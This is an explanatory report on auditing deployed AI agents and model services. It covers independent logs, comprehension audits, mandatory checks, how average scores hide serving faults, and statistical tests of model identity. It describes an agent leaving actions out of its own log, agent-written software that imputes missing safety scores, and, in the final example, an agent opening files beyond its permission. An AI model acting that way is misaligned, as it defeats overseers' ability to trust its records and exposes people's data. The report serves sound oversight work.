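In State B, the auditor gets all three logs and traces one email, tx-19, through them. The agent's log lists a grant. The authorization server logged at 10:02:11 that an employee approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment. The gateway logged the delivery four seconds later, with a matching hash. This email met the policy. The auditor still has to check the other March emails the same way before supporting the claim.

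State C concerns tx-23, an email the agent sent to a press address on March 6. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, under the employee's account, but no grant. The gateway log confirms the delivery. The authorization server's log is complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued a grant, and it contains none. The email therefore violated P-7, which contradicts the claim about March, since that claim covered every email. The employee may well have clicked "yes" and meant it, but the policy requires a grant on the authorization server, and the verdict concerns only that requirement.

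In State D, the agent's entry for tx-31 lists no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to the other logs. The authorization server's log for that hour was lost during a storage migration. As with tx-23, the auditor finds no grant, but this time the lost log may have contained one. The gap in the records doesn't show that a violation occurred, so the auditor marks the email undecidable and reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping problem.

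In State E, the agent's log has valid signatures and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route it doesn't log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. No grant matches the fourth email, but the claim covers only emails the agent sent, and nobody can yet tell who sent this one. The claim stays undecidable until another record, such as the identity of the program that connected to the gateway, settles who sent it.

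Suppose the agent sent 200 such emails in March and the auditor matched 199 of them to grants. The claim is contradicted if the remaining email is like tx-23 and undecidable if it is like tx-31, though the share of matched emails is 99.5% in both cases. Zhao suggests, among other repairs, having the gateway check for a grant before it delivers anything, which would have stopped tx-23.

### What agents change

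Financial auditors have long compared one set of records with another, but this is harder with agents because the agent's own software often writes the only record of an action and of its approval. Zhao therefore sets three conditions for supporting a claim. First, evidence such as a log of every action, written by neither the agent nor its team, must rule out unrecorded violations. Second, an independent record must show that the approval covered the details that matter, such as the recipient and the attachment. Third, the auditor must check that a log is complete as well as unaltered.

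The proofs compare two possible versions of March in which the agent's log is identical. In one, the agent sent emails *a* and *b*, both with grants. In the other, it also sent *c* without a grant and left *c* out of the log. An auditor who reads only that log has to give the same verdict in both versions. "Supported" would be wrong in the second and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, which leaves "undecidable". If the gateway recorded *c*, an auditor who also read the gateway's record could tell the versions apart. The argument about approvals is similar. The agent's software recorded an approval in both versions, but a person approved the email in only one.

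This makes a claim much easier to contradict than to support. One authenticated email and a complete grant log are enough to contradict it, while supporting it requires independent records that would have revealed any violation.

Zhao assumes that independent systems record accurately and that the agent's team can't alter them. In the example, the firm's own IT department exports the gateway log, so it is independent of the agent's team but not of the firm. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient. For example, if the agent could open a webmail site in a browser, messages it sent there would never reach the gateway. Some rules can't be checked with this kind of record. A log can show who received a summary, but someone has to read the summary to judge whether it identifies a client. Zhao has not yet tested the method on a real deployment.

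### Why a signed log can be incomplete

Companies often offer signed logs as proof of what an agent did. In a *hash-chained* log, each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If someone edits or deletes entry 40, the hash stored in entry 41 no longer matches the entry before it. A digital signature shows whose key signed the entries.

Both techniques protect only entries that exist. If the software never writes an entry for the fourth email, the chain is still intact. Whoever holds the signing key can also remove an entry, recompute every hash after it and sign the result again. An outside party who kept a *checkpoint*, a copy of the latest hash from before the change, can expose this rewriting but not an action that was never logged.

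Zhao cites an experiment from *Hearsay*, a September 2026 preprint by Dai and colleagues, in which the researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's harness keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

For the office assistant, the auditor should check the mail server's delivery log against the harness's log to find emails that the harness failed to record, and check the harness's log against the server's to find entries for emails that never went out.

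Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. As amended in July 2026, the duty applies from December 2, 2027, to uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028, to products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. An assistant that summarizes contracts and sends email may well fall outside both lists. Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A company might comply with a log that only the agent's software writes and still be unable to support the claim that a person approved every email.

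An auditor has to talk to the people who oversee a high-risk system to find out whether they understand its limitations and stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that they be able to do both, and even a perfect record of approvals doesn't show what the approver understood.

### Interviews that test understanding

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose a kind of oral examination for AI developers. An auditor chooses a piece of work, such as an experiment or a software component, and studies its code and history. The people responsible then get short notice of a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyze it or answer questions. Together, they must be able to explain the design, what the code does and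 how they developed it. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, beyond what the industry already understands. They fail if their explanation has a single critical gap, and the company must then hold back any release that depends on the work.

Their Case A shows what an auditor might find in such a meeting. The case is fictional, generated by the AI model Claude Fable and edited by the authors. A five-person team has built software that trains many variants of a model, scores each one and automatically sends the best to a queue that other teams use. Coding agents wrote about 70% of the software. The automated tests pass, somebody has reviewed every change, and reviews take a normal amount of time. The team lead explains the design well. The auditor asks what happens to a training run that stops early, and the lead answers that the software leaves it out of the ranking.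 When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague opens the code and finds that it instead gives the unfinished run a partial score and replaces each missing measurement with the median of the completed runs.

The score combines accuracy, a test for lost abilities and a safety measurement. Suppose, with invented numbers and equal weights, that an unfinished run scores 0.95 on the first two and has no safety result. If the median safety score of 0.80 fills the gap, the run's total is (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.80) / 3, or 0.90. A completed run with scores of 0.88, 0.90 and 0.90 gets 0.893 and ranks below the model with no safety measurement. Nobody in the meeting knows whether this has already happened, and the team fails.

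The lead's answer was confident but wrong, and the auditor found the fault by comparing that answer with the code. In the story Bodkin and colleagues tell, the auditors chose this software because the team's output had tripled while review comments per line of code fell, so one metric did point to a problem. Yet Bodkin and colleagues conclude that every process metric was healthy while the gap in understanding grew.

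In Case B, also fictional, an engineer sees a six-point swing in one benchmark, runs the test again and reports only the second result. The engineer can't justify leaving out the first. The team still passes, with recommendations, because the engineer can describe what was done and what remains unknown. A comprehension audit tests whether people understand their work, so a pass doesn't mean the work is right. An auditor checking the benchmark result itself could reasonably fail it.

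Bodkin and colleagues also studied code changes in public AI projects from 224 organizations. Among changes with no detected sign of AI use, a second person reviewed about 80% both in early 2024 and in the nine months to June 2026. But by June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines on these changes had fallen to 46% of the early 2024 level. For changes with signs of AI use, the rate was 36% of that same level. Comments are only a rough sign of attention, but a check that every change has a reviewer could keep passing while reviewers read less and less.

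No AI company has yet tried comprehension audits, and they would also require a fair number of meetings. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

### Combining the results

The lead in Case A had chosen a combined score because separate thresholds held up too many training runs. A separate safety threshold would have stopped the unfinished run only if the software had also left the missing value blank. An audit that adds up the results of its checks has the same two problems: good results make up for bad ones, and missing results have to be given a value.

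Suppose an audit has 100 checks in four sections of 25, covering the model and prompts, permissions, logs, and staff procedures. Deployment A fails five checks, all for out-of-date documents. Deployment B fails four of the same checks, plus the check on the mail credential, which lets the assistant send a contract to anyone. Deployment C fails nine minor checks, all in the section on logs.

| Deployment | Total passes | Lowest section | With the mail credential check mandatory |
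|---|---|---|---|
| A: five outdated documents | 95 of 100 | 23 of 25 | Approved |
| B: open mail credential, four outdated documents | 95 of 100 | 23 of 25 | Blocked |
| C: nine minor faults in the logs | 91 of 100 | 16 of 25 | Approved |

The total is the same for A and B, although no sensible auditor would approve B. Giving the credential check extra weight helps only partly. If it counts for ten points and every other check for one, the maximum is 109. A gets 104, or 95%, and B gets 95, or 87%. But a deployment that fails 14 minor checks and nothing else also gets 95 points. Any weight makes the open credential equivalent to some number of outdated documents.

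Undecidable checks make a total even harder to interpret. Suppose 90 checks pass, 4 fail and 6 are undecidable. The score is 96% if the undecidable checks count as passes, about 95.7% if the auditor leaves them out, and 90% if they count as failures. It is better to report all three numbers.

A pooled score can also combine results that should be kept separate. Zhao gives an example from CatchBench, a benchmark that includes a test of methods for spotting agents with more permissions than they need. One method has an overall F1 score of 0.654, on a scale from 0 to 1 where both misses and false alarms lower the result. Its scores on the six data sources range from 0.411 to 0.961, and on two of them it does slightly worse than a rule that flags every agent.

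An older scoring system was designed to keep strong areas from making up for weak ones. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) lists 28 tests for machine-learning systems at Google, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically on a regular basis. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals. A team with totals of 6, 6, 5 and 1 has 18 of 28 points but a final score of 1, which the researchers interpret as a warning of possible serious holes in reliability. They chose the minimum because they considered all four sections important, but they acknowledged that one person's work on a stronger section doesn't raise the score.

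In the table above, the lowest section score points to Deployment C, whose logs need work, but doesn't separate A from B. Every test in Google's system carries the same weight, so a team could score 6 in each section, enough for the top rating of "exceptional", without any way to return to an earlier model in an emergency. A team also earns points for running a test, and the scoring rules don't cover what happens if the system fails it.

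The interviews that accompanied the list were arguably more useful than the score. Breck and colleagues met 36 Google teams, one of which discovered that a thousand-line file that created its model's inputs had no tests. Another realized that it could not tell if its worldwide service was making poor predictions in a single country. No test on the list was used by more than 80% of the teams. One of the least common tests compared a model's inputs in training with its inputs in use, although differences between the two had caused problems for many teams. The engineers were experienced, so Breck and colleagues concluded that checklists help even experts.

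Failing a mandatory check blocks approval, no matter how many other checks the deployment passes. The auditor and the company should agree on which checks are mandatory before they see any results, since it is tempting to downgrade a check once a deployment has failed it. An undecidable result on a mandatory check should also block approval. Otherwise, a company could get a better verdict by losing a log than by keeping one that reveals a violation.

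If a deployment has 20 mandatory checks, and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly failing a sound system, about 18% of sound deployments will be blocked (1 − 0.99²⁰). Staff who see too many false alarms will look for ways around the checks. The list of mandatory checks should therefore be short and cover only failures that would make a deployment unacceptable by themselves. If a manager makes an exception, the audit report should still show the failure, along with the manager's name, the reason for the exception and the date it expires.

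NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021) came with a warning that control assessments "are not about checklists, simple pass/fail results" or paperwork, but are supposed to help an organization manage its risks. In the fourth revision, assessors report what they found, and a senior official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Mandatory checks limit that official's freedom in advance, which is reasonable when the failure is an open mail credential but not when it is an outdated document. For other checks, the official needs the list of failures more than the total. The total is still useful for tracking one deployment from month to month, as long as the checks stay the same.

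### When to audit again

Audit results become less credible as time passes, according to NIST, and a change in the system or its surroundings can make a new assessment necessary. An assessor who wants to reuse an old result has to identify what has changed since then and whether it matters. Usually only some of the checks need repeating. For the office assistant, the company could agree on these triggers:

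| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, or a model file whose hash has changed | Test requests, and every trial that goes through the model |
| New tool, tool description or credential | All checks on that tool, and the three approval trials |
| New mail server or log storage | Permission tests, and the comparison of the two logs |
| New kind of work, such as payroll | The conditions themselves, then every check they affect |
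| Departure of the only person who understands a component | Interviews about that component |
| An incident | Checks on the parts involved, and a new check if none would have caught it |

When someone leaves, Bodkin and colleagues would require anyone who keeps building on that person's work to show, within a period fixed in advance, that they understand it. They consider two months reasonable for important systems.

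Breck and colleagues advise teams to subscribe to announcements from every service they depend on, because an upgrade to one of them can change what data means without producing values that look strange. Several teams they met had assumed that a larger service would detect any problem for them. But the larger service may have different requirements, and a small system's errors can be hard to spot among the larger service's own errors.

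A vendor may also replace a model but keep its name, without telling customers. The company should therefore give every approval an expiry date, run its test requests on a schedule and repeat the lightweight automatic checks every night, even if no one has reported a change.

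## Serving and product faults that average scores missed

A fault that affects a small share of traffic may barely change the score of a scheduled test run. Anthropic published two accounts of such faults in its own products, in September 2025 and April 2026. Both include enough figures to estimate how large a test would have been needed to detect the faults.

### How a fault disappears in an average

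A system normally completes a share *p* of its tasks. A fault then hits a fraction *f* of requests and lowers the success rate on those requests by *d*. The new average is

(1 − f) × p + f × (p − d) = p − f × d

so the score drops by only f × d.

To look for the drop, a tester runs *n* tasks on a healthy version and *n* on the suspect one (the two *arms* of the test) and compares the success rates, p₁ and p₂. The difference between them varies by chance, with a standard error of √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n). At the usual 5% significance level, the tester reports a fault when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of exceeding that threshold, known as 80% power, the true drop must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Since 2.80² is about 7.85, the number of tasks per arm is

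n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (f × d)²

The table below assumes that the normal success rate is 80% and that the fault lowers it by 50 percentage points on the requests it affects. The fractions of requests affected, 0.8% and 16%, come from a routing fault at Anthropic. In the first row, the average falls by 0.008 × 0.5, or 0.4 points, to 79.6%. The term in square brackets is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.796 × 0.204, or 0.3224, and n is 7.85 × 0.3224 / 0.004², or about 158,000.

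| What the tester samples | Average with the fault | Drop | Square bracket | Tasks per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic, f = 0.8% | 79.6% | 0.4 points | 0.3224 | about 158,000 |
| All traffic, f = 16% | 72% | 8 points | 0.3616 | about 440 |
| Only the faulty servers, f = 100% | 30% | 50 points | 0.3700 | about 12 |

The formula is an approximation that works poorly for very small samples, so the last row needs a few more tasks than 12. The results also depend heavily on *d*. If the fault lowered scores by 10 points instead of 50, the first row would need about 3.9 million tasks per arm and the last about 290.

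A tester can remove the variation between easy and hard tasks by running the same tasks on both versions, but a healthy model's results also differ from run to run. If one task in ten changes its outcome between two healthy runs, detecting the 0.4-point drop still takes roughly 50,000 tasks on each version.

An auditor might be able to detect a routing fault without scoring any tasks. If the log shows which servers handled each request and 0.8% of requests are misrouted, a random sample of 373 entries has a 95% chance of including at least one misrouted request (1 − 0.992³⁷³). The auditor can recognize a misrouted request only if somebody has written down which servers should handle which requests.

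Even a huge test may not help much, because a capable system often recovers from its errors, which makes *d* smaller. The office assistant might open the wrong contract, detect the mistake and search again, and the test would count the task as completed. If the system recovers from four in five of the extra failures, the 50 points become 10, and the test needs the 3.9 million tasks.

Test conditions can also differ from production. If the company tests a separate copy of the system and the fault is on the production servers, *f* is zero in the test even if it is high for employees. If the metric doesn't measure the property that the fault damages, *d* is zero. For example, the office assistant's test score doesn't reflect its open mail credential. Benchmarks themselves can also contain faults.

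### September 2025: three faults on Anthropic's servers

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. At first the company had trouble telling these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The complaints became more frequent, and in late August the company opened an investigation. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the three separate faults it found in the systems that run the models.

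The first was a routing error. From August 5, about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers that engineers had set up for an upcoming version with a *context window* (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread work across its servers sent many more short requests to the wrong ones, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. A tester would have had to run the 440 tasks during that hour for that share of them to be misrouted.

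The fault also affected users unevenly. Routing was "sticky", so after one request went to a wrong server, the follow-ups usually went there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message misrouted. Some had a bad experience for a whole session while others noticed nothing, and their reports contradicted each other. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who reached the model through other companies. It peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic began deploying a fix on September 4 and finished on September 18.

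The second fault began on August 25, when a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or parts of words) that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some programs the models wrote contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the setting.

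The third fault was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software picks from the most likely ones. On the TPUs, the model calculated these probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32-bit numbers for speed. Two steps could then give different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped altogether. Anthropic had already seen this problem in December 2024 and added a workaround.

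In late August 2025 engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. For some *batch sizes* (the number of requests a server processes together) and some model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could make the bug appear or disappear. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4. It did the same for Opus 3 on September 12 after reports that fit the bug, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the problem there.

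Before these releases, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and engineers tried the changes by hand and on small groups of users. The evaluations missed the problems users were reporting. Anthropic attributes this partly to Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes and partly to the company's reliance on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routing change.

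A checklist could have covered each fault, but some checks would have taken more foresight than others. Anyone who knows that there are two kinds of server would think to check that short requests reach the short-context ones. A script can easily search English answers for Thai characters, and Anthropic has since added such a test to its release process. The compiler bug is harder to catch. An auditor could compare the approximate method with an exact one on the same inputs, but would have to try the right batch sizes with the debugging tools off, which few people would have thought to do before August 2025.

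Anthropic switched to the exact method and accepted a small loss of speed. It also developed tests that more reliably distinguish a working installation from a broken one, which raises *d* in the formula, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on production systems, which ensures that *f* isn't zero. The company also promised better tools for investigating user reports. So it mostly concluded that it should measure more sensitively and in the right place, which is compatible with inspecting each component but isn't the same thing.

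### April 2026: three changes to Claude Code

Users complained again in early March 2026, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists causes that were all in the product around the models. The API, which developers use to send requests directly to a model, was unaffected, so testing it would not have found these faults.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default *reasoning effort*, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, the program sometimes thought for so long that it appeared frozen. Anthropic's evaluations had shown that medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Users found the program less intelligent, and most kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Anthropic restored high effort on April 7. The evaluations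 had shown the loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it, so this wasn't really a fault that the scores missed.

The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it with each new request, so the model can see why it made its previous edits. To save money and time, the system also keeps a *cache*, a temporary store of text it has already processed. The cached text expires after a period of inactivity, and the system must then process everything again on the next request. Engineers therefore intended the program to discard the old reasoning just once after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, the program discarded the reasoning on every later turn as well.

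The model kept working with less and less record of what it had been trying to do. Users saw it repeat itself, forget things and choose odd tools. Each shortened request also missed the cache, which Anthropic believes explains separate complaints that people were reaching their usage limits too quickly.

The code had passed several human and automated reviews, as well as unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Once the investigation began, engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They fixed the bug on April 10. In hindsight, a check is simple to write. It would leave a session idle for over an hour, send two more messages, and confirm that the second request still contains the reasoning from the first. But someone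 has to think of testing idle sessions, and none of the reviewers had.

The third change, on April 16, added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and had seen no decline in its chosen evaluations. It removed the instruction on April 20, after running a different kind of test.

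#### Removing one line at a time

In that test, called an *ablation*, engineers removed individual lines from the system prompt and ran evaluations to estimate the effect of each. If the score rises without a line, that line was probably doing harm. In one evaluation, the new instruction lowered the score by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

This method checks the prompt part by part but judges each part by an average score, so the sample sizes above still apply. If the 3% means a fall from 80% to 77%, the formula gives about 2,900 tasks per arm. Testing every line of a 50-line prompt requires 51 versions (the full prompt and one version with each line removed), or about 150,000 task runs. Running the same tasks on every version would reduce this number. Testing 50 harmless lines at the 5% level would also produce two or three false alarms, although the drop appeared in two models, which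 makes chance a less likely explanation here.

Removing one line at a time shows each line's effect only while all the others are present, so it can also miss lines that matter only together. If a prompt has two instructions to be brief, removing either one may change very little, and each will look harmless. Anthropic found that the length limit hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes.

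Line-by-line inspection may not fully explain how the engineers found what the overall score had missed, because they also used a broader set of evaluations than before. Earlier tests had already compared the prompt with and without the new instruction and shown no decline, so the broader evaluations were probably necessary to detect the drop. The line-by-line method then showed which instruction was responsible. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have had to run the broader evaluations on the whole prompt before and after the change, and test the line removals with the original evaluations.

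#### Two models review the faulty code

Anthropic also went back and ran its automated review tool on the code changes behind the caching bug. The tool found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the code repositories needed to understand the change, but it didn't find the bug with Opus 4.6. Anthropic is now making more repositories available in its reviews.

The test covered only one bug, and the people running it already knew the bug was there. Anthropic doesn't report how often Opus 4.7 would find it in repeated attempts, or how many false warnings either model gave. The number of false warnings matters because a reviewer that flags every change would also have found the bug. Still, the result is encouraging for automated inspection, and it suggests that a reviewer needs to see the code on both sides of a change.

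#### What outsiders found

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first to editing files first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in this audit, but the symptoms match the three causes well. A change in the order of an agent's steps can be visible in session files long before it affects the share of tasks completed.

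InfoQ also reports a user's claim that the length instructions were still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. If the claim is true, an auditor who relied on the announcement instead of checking the prompt would have wrongly recorded the instructions as removed. Other users complained that Claude Code hands some work to the cheaper Haiku model and shows this only in its detailed logs.

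Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the exact public version. It will run a broad set of evaluations for every model whenever the Claude Code system prompt changes, and continue the line-by-line tests. Changes that might reduce the models' intelligence will go through a waiting period and a gradual release.

#### How much the two cases prove

Both investigations began with users' reports rather than average scores or systematic inspection of components. In the second case, several rounds of code review had already missed the caching bug. Inspecting individual components was useful later, when engineers had to work out which of many recent changes was responsible.

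The cases are also a selected sample. Companies write postmortems about faults that got past their evaluations, and seldom about faults the evaluations caught before release. Nobody can calculate from these two documents how often average scores miss a fault, or how often a component-by-component inspection would have caught it. The documents do show that average scores can miss faults that annoy thousands of people for weeks, even at a company with strong reasons and ample resources to prevent them.

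### Comparing one model across hosting providers

Customers usually can't inspect a provider's servers or release process, but they can sometimes compare providers. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), any company can run it and sell access. *Token Arena* (2026) reports that 20 or more providers commonly host a popular open model such as Llama 3.3 70B, often in several versions, and that public leaderboards typically average over these differences.

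*You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) sent the same test questions to different providers of six open models. Eleven providers of Llama 3.3 70B scored between 56% and 96% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Cloudflare scored lowest, though it charged about six times as much as DeepInfra, the cheapest provider, which scored 96%. If the other ten providers had all scored 96%, the model's average would still have been 92%, high enough to hide Cloudflare's low score.

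Cloudflare's version also scored 63% on programming problems, where the best provider scored 84%. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it scored 78%, and no other provider scored above 84%. A customer who checked it with MMLU alone would have seen little wrong. Each test used only 100 to 150 questions, so small differences could be chance, but a gap of 40 points is far too large for that. Providers scored close together in most of the other comparisons. When He and colleagues repeated their measurements 13 and 43 days after the first round, the cheapest provider of adequate quality had changed in 4 of 17 cases and then in 2 of 18.

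#### Statistical tests of a model's identity

A benchmark score may stay the same when a provider swaps or compresses a model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test that compares the text itself. It collects answers from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model, and checks whether answers from the two sources differ more than answers from the same source do. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 hosted Llama models. Some pairs of versions produced clearly different text but had almost the same accuracy on programming problems, often because both did badly.

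Newer tests cost much less to run. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly asks a model to make a simple choice, such as picking a number. Some answers come up more often than others, and which ones do depends on the model. In an invented example, a trusted copy picks 7 in 700 of 1,000 answers, while the provider's model picks it in 20 of 50. If the two were the same model, the best estimate of how often it picks 7 would be 720 in 1,050, so about 34 of the provider's 50 answers should have been 7. Under that assumption, a standard chi-squared test puts the probability of a gap this large at less than 1 in 100,000.

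The researchers use five such questions and combine the results so that one very strong difference can count even if the other questions show none. With 50 answers to each question, the test reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time for each of the four models they studied most closely. An audit of 250 requests cost less than five cents. The trusted sample cost up to 96 cents, and an auditor can reuse it.

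However, the test can report a different model when only a setting has changed. When Miao and colleagues told DeepSeek Flash to answer in lowercase or in JSON, a structured data format, the test rejected it at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time after each minor change. *CertClaim* (2026) makes a similar objection to several earlier tests, which compare a service with one reference setup and can therefore flag an honest provider's update as a substitution. An auditor should treat a rejection as a reason to ask the provider what changed.

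A pass is also weak evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao's test on unofficial resellers of well-known models, and cautions that a pass doesn't prove the provider is serving the real model, because the test covers only the sampled requests. A dishonest provider could recognize test questions and send only those to the real model. It could also mix the real model with a cheaper one, which causes the dilution problem again. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore measures how the power of several tests depends on the share of answers that come from a compressed copy.

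#### Watching for changes over time

A customer who is happy with a service may only need to know when it changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x" and records the probabilities that the service reports for the first token of its answer. These vary slightly from request to request, so the method compares averages over many requests. On 290 deliberately altered copies of small models, it distinguished the altered copies from the originals slightly better than a test with 100 algebra questions, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. An hourly check would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

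The researchers then watched 189 hosted models for more than four months and detected 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. They could not independently confirm the changes. Two of the providers they asked declined to give details, though one of those two said it makes changes regularly. Two others didn't reply. At least one suspected change was probably superficial, since the decoded tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same.

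Most providers don't report probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works without them, by searching for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the least random setting, an ordinary prompt nearly always produces the same first token, but these prompts sometimes produce one of the tied tokens and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the model tends to break the tie, so that one of the two tokens stops appearing. Over 23 days the team monitored 53 hosted models and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

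These methods work well when a change affects every request, but they would probably have missed Anthropic's routing error in its first weeks. The daily check in the 2026 study sends five prompts three times each. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, those 15 requests would have had only an 11% chance of including a misrouted one.

#### Moonshot's vendor verifier

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has built a checklist for companies that host them. Its first version, in 2025, concentrated on tool calls. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) gives as the reason that performance varied between hosts and users had no easy way to check it. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an adaptation of the checklist, replays Moonshot's test conversations on a host's service and compares when the model calls a tool and what the call contains against Moonshot's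 own results.

A model's tool calls can all be valid even when it makes the wrong number of them. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists results from November 15, 2025, in which the model made 1,958 tool calls on Moonshot's own service and 1,703 on Fireworks's. Every call on both was valid, so a check of validity alone would have rated the two companies equal. The model made 1,984 calls on Moonshot's faster version of the same service, so ordinary variation seems too small to explain the 13% gap between Moonshot and Fireworks.

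In 2026 Moonshot released a broader version with its K2.6 model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many of the disappointing benchmark scores users reported came from wrong sampling settings, but that more extensive tests then revealed widespread differences between its own service and other hosts. The new version has six tests, chosen to expose particular faults:

| Test | What it is meant to reveal |
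|---|---|
| Settings check | A host that accepts sampling settings the model shouldn't use |
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | A broken image pipeline, in about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro (questions about images) | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Memory faults and damage from compression that appear only in long answers |
| Tool calls | Calls at the wrong time or in an invalid format |
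| SWE-Bench (programming tasks) | Problems in complete agent work |

The first test is a pass-or-fail check that a host must pass before the others begin. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes how the tool sends requests with forbidden values, such as a different temperature (the setting for randomness), and confirms that the service refuses them. The other tests produce scores, but each score reflects a smaller part of the system than a general benchmark score does. The full set took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, so a host is more likely to run it before a release than every night. Moonshot sells access to its models, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. It also uses its own service as the standard for tool calls, so a fault in that service could make a correct host look wrong.

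The tool has found real faults. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running the tool-call test on Kimi K2 with vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. The vLLM installation produced 218 valid tool calls, whereas Moonshot's service had produced 1,286 from 4,000 requests.

The engineer found three causes, all in how the serving software, vLLM, worked with the model's files. First, vLLM dropped a setting that adds a marker to show the model where its reply should begin, so the model often continued the user's text instead. The engineer isolated this cause by building the prompt separately and sending it to a lower-level part of vLLM, which made most of the failures disappear. Second, vLLM converted empty messages into a small data structure, and the model's template pasted the code for that structure into the conversation. Third, vLLM discarded some usable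 tool calls because their IDs had a slightly different format from the one it required.

After the repairs, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000, but 318 of the 1,325 calls were still invalid. Some were for tools not included in the current request, an error that Moonshot's own service prevents with an extra component. vLLM reports an "overall success rate" of 99.925% for the repaired system because 3,997 of the 4,000 requests ran to completion. The counts from the first run also add up to 3,997, although only 218 calls were valid.

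## Inspecting an agent's tools, permissions and messages

Like vLLM's success rate, many tests of agents score how a run ends and ignore the steps that led there.

Suppose the company splits its office assistant into two agents, one that finds and summarizes contracts and one that writes and sends email. An employee asks them to send the law firm a summary of a supplier's contract. The contract agent opens the right file, but it also opens a similarly named one in a personnel folder that the employee has no right to see. It then passes the full text of the supplier's contract, including bank details, to the mail agent, which needs only the summary. The law firm still receives a correct summary, so a test that compares the email with a reference answer will miss both faults.

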